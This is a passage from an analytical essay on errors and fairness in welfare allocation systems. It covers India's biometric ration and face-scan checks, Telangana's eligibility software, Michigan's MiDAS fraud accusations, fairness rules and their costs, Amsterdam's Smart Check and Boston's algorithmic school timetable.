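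The fingerprint checks did not reduce leakage, which was about 20 per cent in the comparison blocks, but they increased the time and trouble of collecting grain. Households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less than similar households in the comparison blocks.

The survey data help explain why the checks achieved so little. At most 3 per cent of ration cards were fake. Much of the leakage came from dealers who gave genuine customers less than their full ration, which can happen even when the customer passes a fingerprint check. The checks detect almost none of this theft, so even a small number of wrongful denials makes them harmful.

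Drèze, Khera and Somanchi call the result "pain without gain" in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. They and another colleague had reached the same verdict after a June 2017 survey of 890 households in 32 Jharkhand villages. Widows, the elderly and manual workers had particular trouble with the machines. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that their trial is consistent with this description of the fingerprint checks alone, but the two groups disagree about what the state did next.

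#### Reconciliation

In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each dealer, a reform called reconciliation. If the records showed that a household had not collected its 20 kg, the dealer would receive 20 kg less the following month. In principle, this stops a dealer from selling the uncollected grain.

But the state applied the rule to past months as well. According to the records, the average dealer in the 87 blocks held more than 7,700 kg of undistributed grain by the end of June, about a month's supply. Officials told dealers to distribute that stock before they got any more, although many had already disposed of some or all of it. Deliveries in those blocks fell by about 38 per cent. In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people there, or 13 per cent of beneficiaries, received nothing.

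Leakage did fall, but the evidence is weaker than the trial's because this part of the study compares conditions before and after the change. Over four months, households bore 49 per cent of the cut in deliveries and dealers bore the rest, so entitled families lost 49 kg for every 51 kg of leakage that reconciliation stopped. The reform therefore did net harm if taking a kilogram from a poor family is more than about 1.04 times as bad as a dealer stealing one.

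Most of the effect on both leakage and households faded within three months. The state suspended reconciliation after four months and brought it back in August 2018, after the study had ended.

Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell but that legitimate beneficiaries were substantially harmed, with 1.5 to 2 million losing access to their benefits at some point during the reforms. They also argue that reconciliation could have worked without hurting households if the state had ignored past stocks. They base this on the 45 comparison blocks, where dealers had only two months of recorded surplus and the disruption was smaller.

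Drèze and colleagues object that this extrapolation is speculative and uses noisy data. They think the fall in leakage is better described as a temporary recovery of grain that had already leaked, and they criticise summaries that gave the impression that the randomised trial itself had found a reduction. In a reply, Muralidharan and colleagues defend their methods and point out that their critics accept most of the findings.

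The critics are right about the summaries, because the trial found no reduction in leakage. The clean-slate idea is still plausible, since much of the damage came from charging dealers for grain they no longer had. But a clean slate would not solve another problem that Drèze and colleagues describe. Before reconciliation, a dealer might give rice to a widow whose worn fingerprints the machine couldn't read, because he lost nothing by it. Afterwards, doing so would reduce his next delivery. As a result, more of the machine's false alarms now end in a denial, even though its false-alarm rate hasn't changed.

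Jharkhand's earlier progress also suggests that programmes can sometimes reduce both errors at once. Surveys between 2001 and 2008 put leakage at 80 to 85 per cent. By early 2017 it had fallen to about 20 per cent in blocks without fingerprint checks, after the state had computerised its records, extended coverage and made people more aware of what they were due. Drèze and colleagues credit such reforms with reducing both corruption and exclusion.

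### Deleted and inactive ration cards

In mid-2017 Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that had no Aadhaar number attached, and called them fake. The state gave totals from 300,000 to 1.16 million. The survey by Muralidharan and colleagues found that most of these cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than others. According to Drèze and colleagues, nobody told these households that their cards had been cancelled. Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl from one of the households, died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

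Deletions have continued across India, and official figures in The Siasat Daily's *States/UTs delete 2.49 cr ration cards since 2020* (2025) add up to 24.9 million cards between 2020 and 2025. The government attributes most of them to duplicate or ineligible cards, mismatches in electronic identity checks (e-KYC), deaths and permanent migration, according to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* (2025). Haryana, with about 2 per cent of India's population, made almost a third of the deletions in 2025, according to figures reported by ETV Bharat (2026). It is very unlikely that a third of the country's ineligible households lived there, so state practice seems to matter a great deal.

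The government defends the removals by saying that each one makes room for someone in need. The law caps the programme at 813.5 million people. In June 2026 the food minister, Pralhad Joshi, said states had removed 22.1 million ineligible people and could issue nearly 30 million more cards, as News Arena India's *Govt may issue nearly 3 crore more ration cards* (2026) reports. He said the aim was to get grain to the needy, not to save money.

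Delhi shows how this can work. In July 2026 it cancelled 179,825 ration cards, about 144,000 of them because tax records showed a household member earning more than 600,000 rupees a year. The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026) reports that the city planned to issue about 200,000 new cards. Delhi raised its income limit from 120,000 to 250,000 rupees that month, after the checks, but households with a member earning more than 600,000 would have been ineligible under either limit.

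However, a parliamentary committee found that about 7.9 million places were already empty nationwide, according to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian institute that analyses legislation. A shortage of places was therefore not the main obstacle nationally, though some states may have been full. Where places are empty, removing someone doesn't help anyone else get in, so a deletion has to be judged by whether that person was entitled.

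Some of the evidence behind the deletions is weak. A data-matching exercise that drew on tax, vehicle and company records flagged 85.1 million people as suspect, and states had deleted 21.2 million of them by the time Daily Excelsior's *50,000 ration cards in J&K deleted in 5 yrs* reported the figures. The parliamentary committee used a narrower list of 29.1 million suspect entries. About three-quarters of those were inactive cards, unused for some time, rather than duplicates or cards of people who had died.

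Under a national rule, states must temporarily disable any ration card that a household has not used for six months, then visit the household and complete an identity check within three months (The Tribune, *Centre mandates e-KYC for ration cards every 5 years*). The latest round covers 15.8 million cards (Hindustan Times, *Centre to disable 15.8 million 'inactive' ration cards from October*, 2026). Households that lost access on 1 October have until about the end of December to prove that they qualify.

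Not using a ration card is sometimes a good proxy for not needing food. Kerala Kaumudi's *17.85 lakh ration cardholders in Kerala may stop receiving food grains* reports that officials are looking for people who got a card mainly to qualify for other schemes, such as health insurance. But a card also goes unused when a labourer works away from home or a widow gives up on the fingerprint machine. If the machine wrongly denies her grain for six months, her lack of transactions becomes evidence for wrongly disabling her card. Officials could prevent this by visiting her before they disable it. If they visit afterwards, she goes without grain in the meantime.

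### Face scans for pregnant women

A separate programme gives take-home rations to pregnant women, new mothers and young children through village childcare centres called anganwadis. Since July 2025, workers have had to verify recipients with a facial scan in a government app, the Poshan Tracker. The government's Press Information Bureau says such checks prevent leakage and remove "ghost" entries for people who don't exist.

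Decode's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food to Pregnant Women Across India* (2026), an investigation by an Indian news outlet, describes several women whose faces the app failed to match with their old Aadhaar photographs. One, anaemic and nine months pregnant, had gone four months without the ration. Another had lost hers after giving birth. Her photograph was eight years old, and the phone that would receive her one-time password was with her husband on a building site in Delhi.

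By the end of 2025, 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people, or 59 per cent, had received rations through facial recognition, though Decode gives the share as 52.7 per cent. The figures don't establish that the others were "locked out", as Decode describes them, because some may have received food without a scan, and many centres in Jharkhand had no food to hand out.

The official figures soon improved. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 97.87 per cent of 43.7 million active recipients had passed the identity and face checks, while 932,322 had not. The rate was 99.94 per cent in Karnataka and 74.99 per cent in Arunachal Pradesh. Two members of parliament asked how many people had received their food late or not at all because of the checks, and the ministry pointed to its safeguards without giving a number. The app can match faces offline, a woman can nominate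 someone to collect for her, and each person has to pass the check only once.

Part of the improvement may have come from removing people from the list. Workers told Decode that supervisors wanted 100 per cent completion and instructed them to remove women who repeatedly failed the scan. Suppose 90 of 100 women at a centre pass. If the worker deletes eight of the ten who failed, the pass rate rises from 90 per cent to 97.8 per cent, and eight women lose their food. The national list shrank by 3.6 million people between the two dates. But children also outgrow the programme, and the two totals may use different definitions, so this drop doesn't show how many people workers removed for failing a scan.

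One supervisor told workers in a message that future rations would depend on how many people were authenticated by face. This recreates the incentive that reconciliation gave Jharkhand's dealers. For now, some workers make up for the errors themselves. One in Jharkhand had instructions to remove at least four children after their mothers' scans failed, but she kept feeding them by stretching the food she had. Decode's *India's Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026) describes a four-year-old who attends her village centre every day but has no record in the app.

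Preventing fraud could still justify some of this, but the ministry has published no figure for fraudulent claims prevented. Without one, nobody can calculate the break-even ratio.

### Telangana's eligibility software

Fingerprint and face checks verify identity, while Samagra Vedika, a system in the southern state of Telangana, helps officials judge whether a person is poor enough to qualify. It combines records from several government databases into a profile of each resident. According to the Pulitzer Center, officials have had to consult it since 2016 before deciding an application. They could accept its result or reject it with reasons and evidence.

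The official makes the final decision under this rule, but agreeing with the software takes less work than disagreeing. The software also has its own threshold for what counts as a match, because records rarely match perfectly. A strict threshold misses a car owner whose name has two spellings, while a loose one can assign his car to a poor man with a similar name and make that man's family look ineligible.

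Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards without giving their holders a hearing. The Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* puts the number at 2.1 million and reports that the state used 17 parameters. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered the state to verify all the cancelled cards in the field. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that the judges told the state's lawyers, "It is not a luxury litigation". The order required checks that should have come before the cancellations, and it came years late for many of the families.

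Some women also sued in the state's High Court, which found two of them eligible in November 2023. They still had to wait for the state to issue new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that by January 2024 Telangana was using the same system to process applications for new cards. Amnesty International (2024) tried to audit Samagra Vedika but couldn't finish because it had trouble getting access to the software.

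### Forty thousand accusations in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency automated its search for fraud in October 2013 with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The software compared benefit claims with employers' wage records. When the two did not match, it could send the claimant a questionnaire, treat a missing reply as a sign of fraud and issue a finding without staff reviewing the case.

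Employers reported pay by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. One flaw in the software was that it could spread a quarter's pay evenly across all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in six weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 a week, even in the weeks when she was claiming benefits.

By 2015 the system had accused about 40,000 people of fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. When it later reviewed about 22,000 of the findings, it overturned 93 per cent. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake.

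The 93 per cent is the share of accusations that were false, not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest claimants who were accused. With seven correct findings for every 93 false ones, the break-even ratio is about 0.08, so the system did net harm unless missing a fraud was at least 13 times as bad as accusing an innocent person.

Nobody could have seen this from the agency's accounts at the time. An accusation over $1,000 in benefits added as much as $5,000 to what the agency was owed, whether or not it was true. Money taken from a tax refund was recorded as income as soon as it arrived. Someone had to reopen the case and examine the evidence to discover that an accusation was false, and the agency had automated the findings to avoid that work. If the 22,000 findings were all for the same amount, $93 of every $100 they brought in came from people who had committed no fraud.

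Many people didn't know they had been accused, because the agency often sent notices to old addresses or to online accounts they had stopped checking once they found work. Some first learned of the accusation when the state took their money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed such people to sue the state for damages, seven years after the automated findings had stopped.

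### Why refusals go uncounted

An agency that relies on appeals to find its mistakes will miss most of them. In the example with a threshold of 70, the check flagged 4,900 households, 1,900 of them wrongly. Suppose a fifth of those 1,900 households appeal and nine in ten appeals succeed. The agency then records 342 wrongful denials. If it treats the other 4,558 cases as wrongful payments stopped, it will calculate a break-even ratio of more than 13, when the true figure is 1.6.

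Households that appeal are also unlikely to be typical. To appeal, people have to know they have lost the benefit, understand why, find the right documents and get to an office that is open and working. The pregnant woman in Bihar whom Decode interviewed made two four-kilometre trips to update her photograph, and both times staff told her the server was down. A family with a car and a relative who knows the rules will do better. Counting successful appeals therefore understates wrongful denials most among the people for whom a denial does the most harm.

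Complaints have the same weakness. The Indian government told parliament in 2025 that it had received no specific complaint of wrongful cancellation. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution said that no state had sent it information about cancellations linked to identity checks, and that no exclusions caused by failed authentication had been reported from Maharashtra, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Sees 1.5 Lakh Ration Cards Deleted Over Five Years*. These answers may be accurate, but Telangana's cancellations had reached the Supreme Court three years earlier, so the lack of complaints to the ministry is poor evidence that nobody was wrongly removed.

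People who give up before anyone refuses them leave even less trace. An anganwadi worker in Jharkhand told Decode that nearly ten women had dropped out of her centre since the face scans began, and that some had tired of failing them. Nobody had rejected an application from them, so they had no decision to appeal. An official looking at the records would see only that the centre needed fewer rations, and would have to ask the women to find out why.

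## Choosing a fairness rule and paying for it

A programme can reduce total wrongful denials and still leave most of the remaining ones with a single group, such as widows whose fingerprints a machine can't read. Deciding whether that is acceptable requires a fairness rule, which states what must be equal between people or who should come first. Several such rules exist, and they often conflict.

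### What should be equal

Suppose children in district A eat 1,600 kcal a day at home and children in district B eat 1,400. The districts have the same number of children, and an agency has enough food to add an average of 300 kcal per child.

Under a rule of **equal amounts**, every child gets 300 kcal, and the children in B stay 200 kcal behind those in A. Under **equal outcomes**, each child in A gets 200 kcal and each child in B gets 400, so they all reach 1,800 kcal.

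**Priority to the worst off** leads to the same plan here, but would lead to a different one if a bad road limited B's deliveries to 100 kcal per child, so that children there could get at most 1,500 kcal. Strict equality would then forbid sending any food to A, where children already get more. Priority to the worst off would allow the rest of the food to go to A, since this takes nothing from B.

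An **equal burden of change** rule compares each group with its own past. If the agency cuts everyone's ration by 100 kcal, both districts bear the same change and the gap between them stays the same. This rule takes account of the plans people have built around existing arrangements, but it also preserves any unfairness in those arrangements.

**Equal error rates** apply to decisions about who qualifies. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 in the first group and 100 in the second are ineligible. A check flags 60 per cent of ineligible applicants and 5 per cent of entitled ones in both groups:

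| | Ineligible and flagged | Entitled but flagged | Share of flagged applicants who are entitled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 120 | 40 | 25% |
| Second group | 60 | 45 | 43% |

The false-alarm rates are equal, yet a flagged applicant in the second group is much more likely to be innocent. The agency could equalise the last column instead, but the false-alarm rates would then usually differ. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) cites proofs that several reasonable criteria of this kind cannot all hold at once. Better software doesn't remove the conflict unless it makes no mistakes, so someone has to choose which error rate to equalise.

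### What a fairness rule costs

The **price of fairness** is the share of the total benefit that a planner gives up by imposing a fairness rule. Das credits the idea to Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, among others.

```
price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the rule) / largest possible total
```

Suppose a programme has a budget of 120, and a meal costs 1 in district A and 2 in district B, which is harder to reach. The programme can provide at most 120 meals, all in A. If both districts must get the same number of meals, each gets 40. The total falls to 80, and the price of fairness is one third. If the programme must spend the same amount in each district, A gets 60 meals and B gets 30. The total is 90, and the price of fairness is one quarter.

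These prices depend on treating every meal as equally valuable. If each district has only 60 children and each child needs one meal, A can't use 120 meals. The largest useful total is then 90, with 60 meals in A and 30 in B. Equal spending reaches that total, so its price is zero, and the price of equal meals drops from one third to one ninth.

Even in larger districts, the first meals probably do more good than later ones, because schools can give them to the hungriest children. Suppose the benefit to each district is the square root of the number of meals it gets:

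| Plan | Meals in A | Meals in B | Price, counting meals | Price, counting benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most meals | 120 | 0 | 0% | 18% |
| Most benefit | 80 | 20 | 17% | 0% |
| Equal spending | 60 | 30 | 25% | 1% |
| Equal meals | 40 | 40 | 33% | 6% |

Sending everything to A gives the most meals but the least benefit of the four plans. Compared with the best plan on each measure, equal spending loses many meals but almost no benefit. The square root is only an illustration. If B's children were so much hungrier that each meal did more than twice as much good there, the best plan could send every meal to B.

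A high price of fairness can mean that a rule wastes food, or that the total leaves out the reason people wanted the rule. An official who hears that a fairness rule reduces the programme's total by a third should ask what the analyst counted. The calculation is still useful once the total is sensible. In this example, it shows that equal meals reduce the total more than equal spending does by either measure, and supporters of equal meals would need to explain why the extra loss is justified.

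### Why institutions mix their rules

Economists usually judge an allocation by adding up everyone's welfare, or by looking at the person who has least. Das points out that hospitals, draft boards and other institutions have shared out scarce goods and burdens for centuries, often by rules that match neither measure. The study of these rules is called **local justice**, after a 1992 book by the political philosopher Jon Elster.

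Under some of the rules, institutions ignore welfare and allocate by lottery, quota, age, influence or waiting time (which a deprivation cost converts into money). Three other rules depend on how well off a person is before and after getting help. Suppose a clinic has one place left on a feeding programme and scores children's health from 0 to 100. The programme would raise Amina from 10 to 30, Bilal from 40 to 80 and Chen from 85 to 95. The clinic would pick Amina if it chose by greatest need, Bilal if it chose by greatest improvement, and Chen if it chose by best health after treatment.

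Das argues that none of these rules is best everywhere. Transplant services usually put the sickest patients first, although treating people earlier in their illness might save more life overall. One reason is that people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them. Military doctors and overloaded intensive care units instead treat whoever will gain most. Das and two colleagues found that treating those who will improve most often has a lower price of fairness than putting the most vulnerable first. They suggest that this partly explains why societies accept that rule in short emergencies.

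Another reason to mix rules is that need is hard to measure, and people have a motive to exaggerate it if a higher score brings help. Das mentions reports of this in homelessness services in Los Angeles. A child's age or a date on a waiting list is much easier to check. India's food programmes use both kinds of test. Subsidised grain depends on poverty, and take-home rations depend on pregnancy or a child's age.

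Rules that are sensible individually can produce bad results together. A single man with no children may come last for housing, then for a food parcel, then for a place at a clinic, even though each office treated him reasonably. Long practice doesn't make a rule right. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee choosing which patients would get kidney dialysis relied heavily on judgements of social worth that reflected its members' values and biases.

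### Ranking people or dividing the budget

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two ways of giving priority when there isn't enough for everyone. In hierarchical prioritisation, an agency ranks categories of people and serves everyone in the first before moving to the second. If supplies run out partway through a category, everyone in it has the same chance. In weighted prioritisation, each category gets a fixed share of the supplies. (These shares divide a budget, so they are not weights in an objective function.)

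```
chance under fixed shares = min(1, share of budget × budget / people in the category)
```

They then ask how each method affects groups that cut across the categories. Suppose 1,000 households apply for rations, and an agency gives priority to the 200 with young children. Half of the 1,000 are newcomers, and 150 of these have young children. The other half are long-settled, and only 50 of them do. The agency either ranks the families with children first or reserves half the rations for them:

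| Rations | Method | Newcomers served | Settled households served | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ranking | 3% | 1% | 2 points | 3.0 |
| 20 | Fixed shares | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.8 points | 1.5 |
| 100 | Ranking | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 100 | Fixed shares | 11.9% | 8.1% | 3.8 points | 1.5 |
| 400 | Either | 47.5% | 32.5% | 15 points | 1.5 |

Newcomers do better than settled households because more of them have young children, not because anyone has discriminated. When officials allocate 20 rations by ranking, the two groups' chances of getting food differ by two percentage points, which an official may find reassuring. A settled family may notice instead that newcomers are three times as likely to get food. Moon and Guha argue that the ratio may be closer to how people experience the system.

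Moon and Guha applied both methods, ranking people and reserving homes for each group, to shelter data from a large North American city, giving families priority over single adults for permanent housing. With enough homes for 5 per cent of the shelter population, ranking would house 5.5 per cent of refugee claimants and 4.4 per cent of everyone else, making refugee claimants about 26 per cent more likely to be housed. Reserving 70 per cent of homes for families and 30 per cent for single adults would cut this difference to 13 per cent, though Moon and Guha chose those shares arbitrarily.

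They also write that relative disparities under ranking can become arbitrarily large as resources run out, but the disparity becomes extreme only if one group barely appears in the top category. In the ration example, newcomers remain three times as likely as settled households to get a ration at any supply up to 200, because only families with children get anything and newcomers make up three-quarters of them. If only two of the 200 families with children were settled households, newcomers would be 99 times as likely to get one.

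Fixed shares reduce the disparity, but they have a drawback that the model doesn't measure. With 100 rations, ranking leaves 100 families with young children unserved, and fixed shares leave 150. If those families are in greater need, the agency has made the two groups more equal by feeding fewer of the people it most wanted to reach. Moon and Guha don't reject prioritisation, and they acknowledge that lotteries may be unacceptable when some people's needs are far more acute. Their stronger point is that a ranking that causes little resentment when most people get something may cause much more after a budget cut, even if the algorithm hasn't changed.

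### Amsterdam's attempt at equal errors

In a project called Smart Check, Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in 2025. The city trained the model on the results of past investigations to give each new application a risk score, and left nationality and gender out of the model's inputs.

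Leaving out sensitive characteristics was not enough, because other facts about a person can act as proxies for them. The city's team measured bias by comparing how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups, and found that it did so more often for applicants with a migrant background. The team then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted when the model learned. This largely closed the gap on past cases.

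In 2023 the city tried the model on live applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. The trial also did not show that the model was better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. Both justifications for the project were now gone, and the city ended it.

The reversal shows why a correction made on old data may not last. This year's applicants differ from the people officials chose to investigate in the past, so a correction tuned to those earlier cases can overshoot on new ones. Chance can also contribute. If a check has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each person in two groups of 500 entitled people, random variation alone will often produce a gap of two percentage points between the groups' error rates, and occasionally one of nearly four.

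Stopping was reasonable, but it left the first screening to caseworkers, whose mistakes may also fall more heavily on some groups. A city that requires its software's errors to be equal across groups has good reason to measure its caseworkers' errors the same way.

### Boston's buses and start times

Boston's school timetable is one of the best-documented cases of a public body optimising for cost and fairness together, though it is not a food programme. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, recounts it in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). According to the first part of her essay, the city spent $120 million on busing nearly 30,000 pupils in 2016.

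To save money, the district staggers its start times so that one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning. A 1990 policy divided schools into groups starting at 7.30, 8.30 and 9.30. The groups were supposed to swap every five years, but they never did. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8, although research links early starts to poor sleep and health in teenagers. Poorer students were more likely than others to have the earliest starts.

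The district held a public contest in 2017 to find a better system, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, explain how their routing model works:

1. It assigns pupils to stops within walking distance, using as few stops as it can.
2. For each school, it links the stops into several alternative sets of bus trips. Some sets need fewer buses and others have shorter rides.
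3. It picks one set for each school so that buses can easily go on from one school to the next.
4. It joins the trips into a full schedule for each bus.

The third step matters because the best routes for one school can be bad for the whole city. In tests on invented districts, giving the model two alternatives per school instead of one improved the result by 20 per cent.

The model's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes staff planned by hand. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year, to make the change easier, and saved almost $5 million. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that this cut was 7 per cent of the fleet. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes, and there were no protest marches against the change.

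#### Choosing the goals

The second model chose start times, with an objective function that added up several goals:

```
minimise     Σ (weight of goal k) × (cost of the timetable under goal k)
subject to   each school has exactly one start time from its allowed list
```

The model scores each timetable partly on individual schools, such as a penalty for starting a high school at 7.30, and partly on pairs of schools, such as how easily one bus could serve both. It uses the pairwise scores as a proxy for the transport bill, because working out the full routes for every possible timetable would take far too long.

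The district first asked parents and staff to rate each start time from 1 to 7. According to Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the School Committee, 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff replied. Times between 8 and 8.30 were the most popular, but at one large elementary school each listed time had at least one parent who liked it and one who didn't. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils also had lower response rates, so maximising the survey score would have given those families less say.

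The district therefore stopped trying to maximise satisfaction and took its goals from broader community consultation. It wanted to have more high school students start after 8 a.m. and fewer elementary pupils finish after 4 p.m., give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, and save money on transport to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to do this equitably. The School Committee approved the policy unanimously in December 2017.

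#### The timetable and the protests

| | Old timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8.00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4.00 | 33% | 15% |
| Elementary schools starting at 7.15 | 6 | 29 |

The first two rows are goals the district had set. The third comes from a parent's opinion piece (Karp, *BPS Parent*). The new timetable would have saved another $12 million a year, or up to $18 million by Bertsimas and colleagues' estimate. It would have changed start times at 85 per cent of schools, by a median of one hour.

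Families learned their new school times in December, nine months before they were to take effect. The Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times* reported that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier. One elementary school in Roxbury would finish at 1.55 instead of 4.10, and a father there expected his five-year-old to spend up to 11 hours a day at school and in after-school care. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. Parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" to a School Committee meeting, where about 80 people testified against the plan.

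The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew it on 22 December. In a letter reproduced in *Read Boston superintendent's letter on decision not to implement the new school* (2017), he wrote that the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

### Why Boston's timetable failed

One explanation is that families who had done well under the old timetable defended their advantage. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Joichi Ito of the MIT Media Lab describes coming round to this view after co-writing an article that criticised the district. The MIT team showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where white families made up about 15 per cent. He concluded that many of the changes went against privileged families, and that families who gained had probably paid less attention.

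This helps explain who was loudest, but not why groups representing the intended beneficiaries also objected. The Boston branch of the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and two other groups opposed the plan in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*. They supported later starts for high schools, but argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, and so would struggle more with a school day ending at 1.15 or 1.55. The district had shown that the changes fell evenly across racial groups, and the civil rights groups replied that this was not the same as equity. A cleaner who can't leave work would find an hour's change harder to manage than a lawyer with flexible hours.

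The two sides also disagreed about who would gain. Goodman reports that about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would start between 8 and 9, more than before in every group. The civil rights groups said the plan would put over two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80 per cent of Asian ones, outside those hours. Both could be true if high school students gained the desirable start times that younger children lost. However, in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times*, the parents' group QUEST interprets the district's analysis as showing that families of every race would lose desirable start times. Settling this would require figures for each racial group broken down by age.

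#### What the objective left out

The district's goals were also one-sided. They penalised elementary schools for finishing after 4, but not for starting at 7.15 or finishing at 1.15. Moving young children's days earlier freed buses for the high schools and counted as progress, however early the days became. The survey had shown that parents disliked such times, but by then the district had set the survey score aside.

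The priority for special-needs pupils didn't prevent odd results either. The Henderson School, which teaches disabled and other children together from kindergarten to grade 12, would have started at 7.15 instead of 8.30. Roy Karp's three-year-old daughter went there with a walker, a feeding tube and a nurse, and the family needed almost two hours to get her out of the house. Giving extra weight to special-needs schools as a group can raise their average score while leaving one of them much worse off. A constraint on each school's start time would have prevented this.

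Disruption was the largest omission, though the model could have included it. Bertsimas and colleagues list limiting change from current times among the goals it can handle. But Goodman reports that "minimizing overall change in the system" had lost out to the other goals when the district chose its priorities. Officials had decided to give disruption little or no weight.

Counting the disruption would have taken some care. With a penalty of one point per minute, moving one school by two hours counts the same as moving four schools by half an hour. Squaring the minutes makes the two-hour move count four times as much as the four smaller moves together, which better fits what parents were angry about. Under either penalty, a cap of, say, one hour per school would have protected families from the worst changes.

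The saving also shrinks when families' costs are included. Parents spoke of paying thousands of dollars a year more for after-school care. If 6,000 families had each paid an extra $2,000, their costs would have equalled the entire $12 million saving. The district would still have had the money for classrooms, but it would have come from those families.

A strong argument against penalising changes to start times is that the old times favoured better-off families, so any penalty would protect their advantage. A penalty would also be expensive, because the cheapest timetable the team found needed 450 buses, 80 fewer than the best routes for the existing times. But a district can aim for fairer start times and still limit how far any school moves in one year. It could also put a heavier penalty on changes at schools where parents have the least flexible jobs.

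#### Whether more consultation would have helped

The district held 17 meetings, and its website had more than 10,000 views, but it asked people about start times in general, before they could see what would happen to their own schools. Karp complained that the council of special-education parents heard of the policy only two days before its announcement. The district's slides list a meeting with that council on 13 November, two days before the presentation to the School Committee.

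Citizens for Public Schools' *Statement on Boston Public Schools Start Times to Boston School Committee* says that nobody had asked students, although the district recorded meeting more than 100 of them. A youth programme surveyed about three dozen students, and all of them opposed the plan. They said later finishes would make it harder to collect younger siblings or get to a job. Three dozen students from one programme can't represent a whole city, but the objective function didn't include the problems they raised.

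Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, attribute Boston's failure to stakeholders feeling excluded. Sébastien Martin had been on the MIT team, so he is partly judging his own project. Ito thinks people would have accepted the timetable if they had understood its aims. That seems optimistic, since explaining the aims would not have covered the cost of after-school care. Consulting people on a draft timetable would have been more useful for finding out what the objective lacked while there was still time to change it.

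The best-supported of the four explanations is that the objective did not account for disruption. The superintendent gave this reason, the MIT team later agreed, and it fits the opposition from both rich and poor families. Privilege probably made the protests louder, and because the district consulted people late, it learned of the omission only through the protests.

#### San Francisco's second attempt

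Arthur Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian of Yale in San Francisco. Delarue told UVA Darden, his business school, that they stopped looking for the best timetable and looked for many that were good enough. A simpler estimate of transport costs let the model produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. District staff could select constraints in a spreadsheet and see what was possible. They could also see the disruption to existing routines alongside the cost, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

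San Francisco changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saves more than $5 million a year on transport, according to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. In a survey a year later, most elementary school parents and staff approved of the changes.

The comparison with Boston is encouraging but imperfect. California law was about to require later starts, so keeping the old timetable was not an option. Schools had also been teaching online during the pandemic, so many families had no school run to disrupt. A majority approved overall, but a student project at Georgia Tech found an average satisfaction score of 3.41 among Asian families and 2.98 among African American families.

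## Who sets the weights

The district in Boston had chosen its goals before families saw how the new timetable would affect them. A public body can set weights in four ways. Officials can choose the weights themselves or survey the public. They can also help the people involved build models of their own priorities and then combine the models, or give people a budget and infer the weights from their choices.

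These sources differ most in how well they reveal harms that the designers haven't thought of. For example, planners might choose a ration with dried beans that take three hours to boil, without knowing that the families who receive it are short of firewood.

| Source of the weights | How the planners might find out |
|---|---|
| Officials | Field staff hear about it and pass it on |
| Survey | A question happens to mention fuel, or people can add comments |
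| Participants' own models | Someone raises fuel when the group decides which factors to include |
| Choices made with a budget | Families avoid the beans, though their choices don't explain why |

Officials usually set the weights, with good reason, because they answer for the budget and elected politicians can overrule them. But officials may know little about people's kitchens. Even when they learn of a harm, they may give it no weight, as happened when Boston set aside its survey of parents.

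### What claimants want and what others think they want

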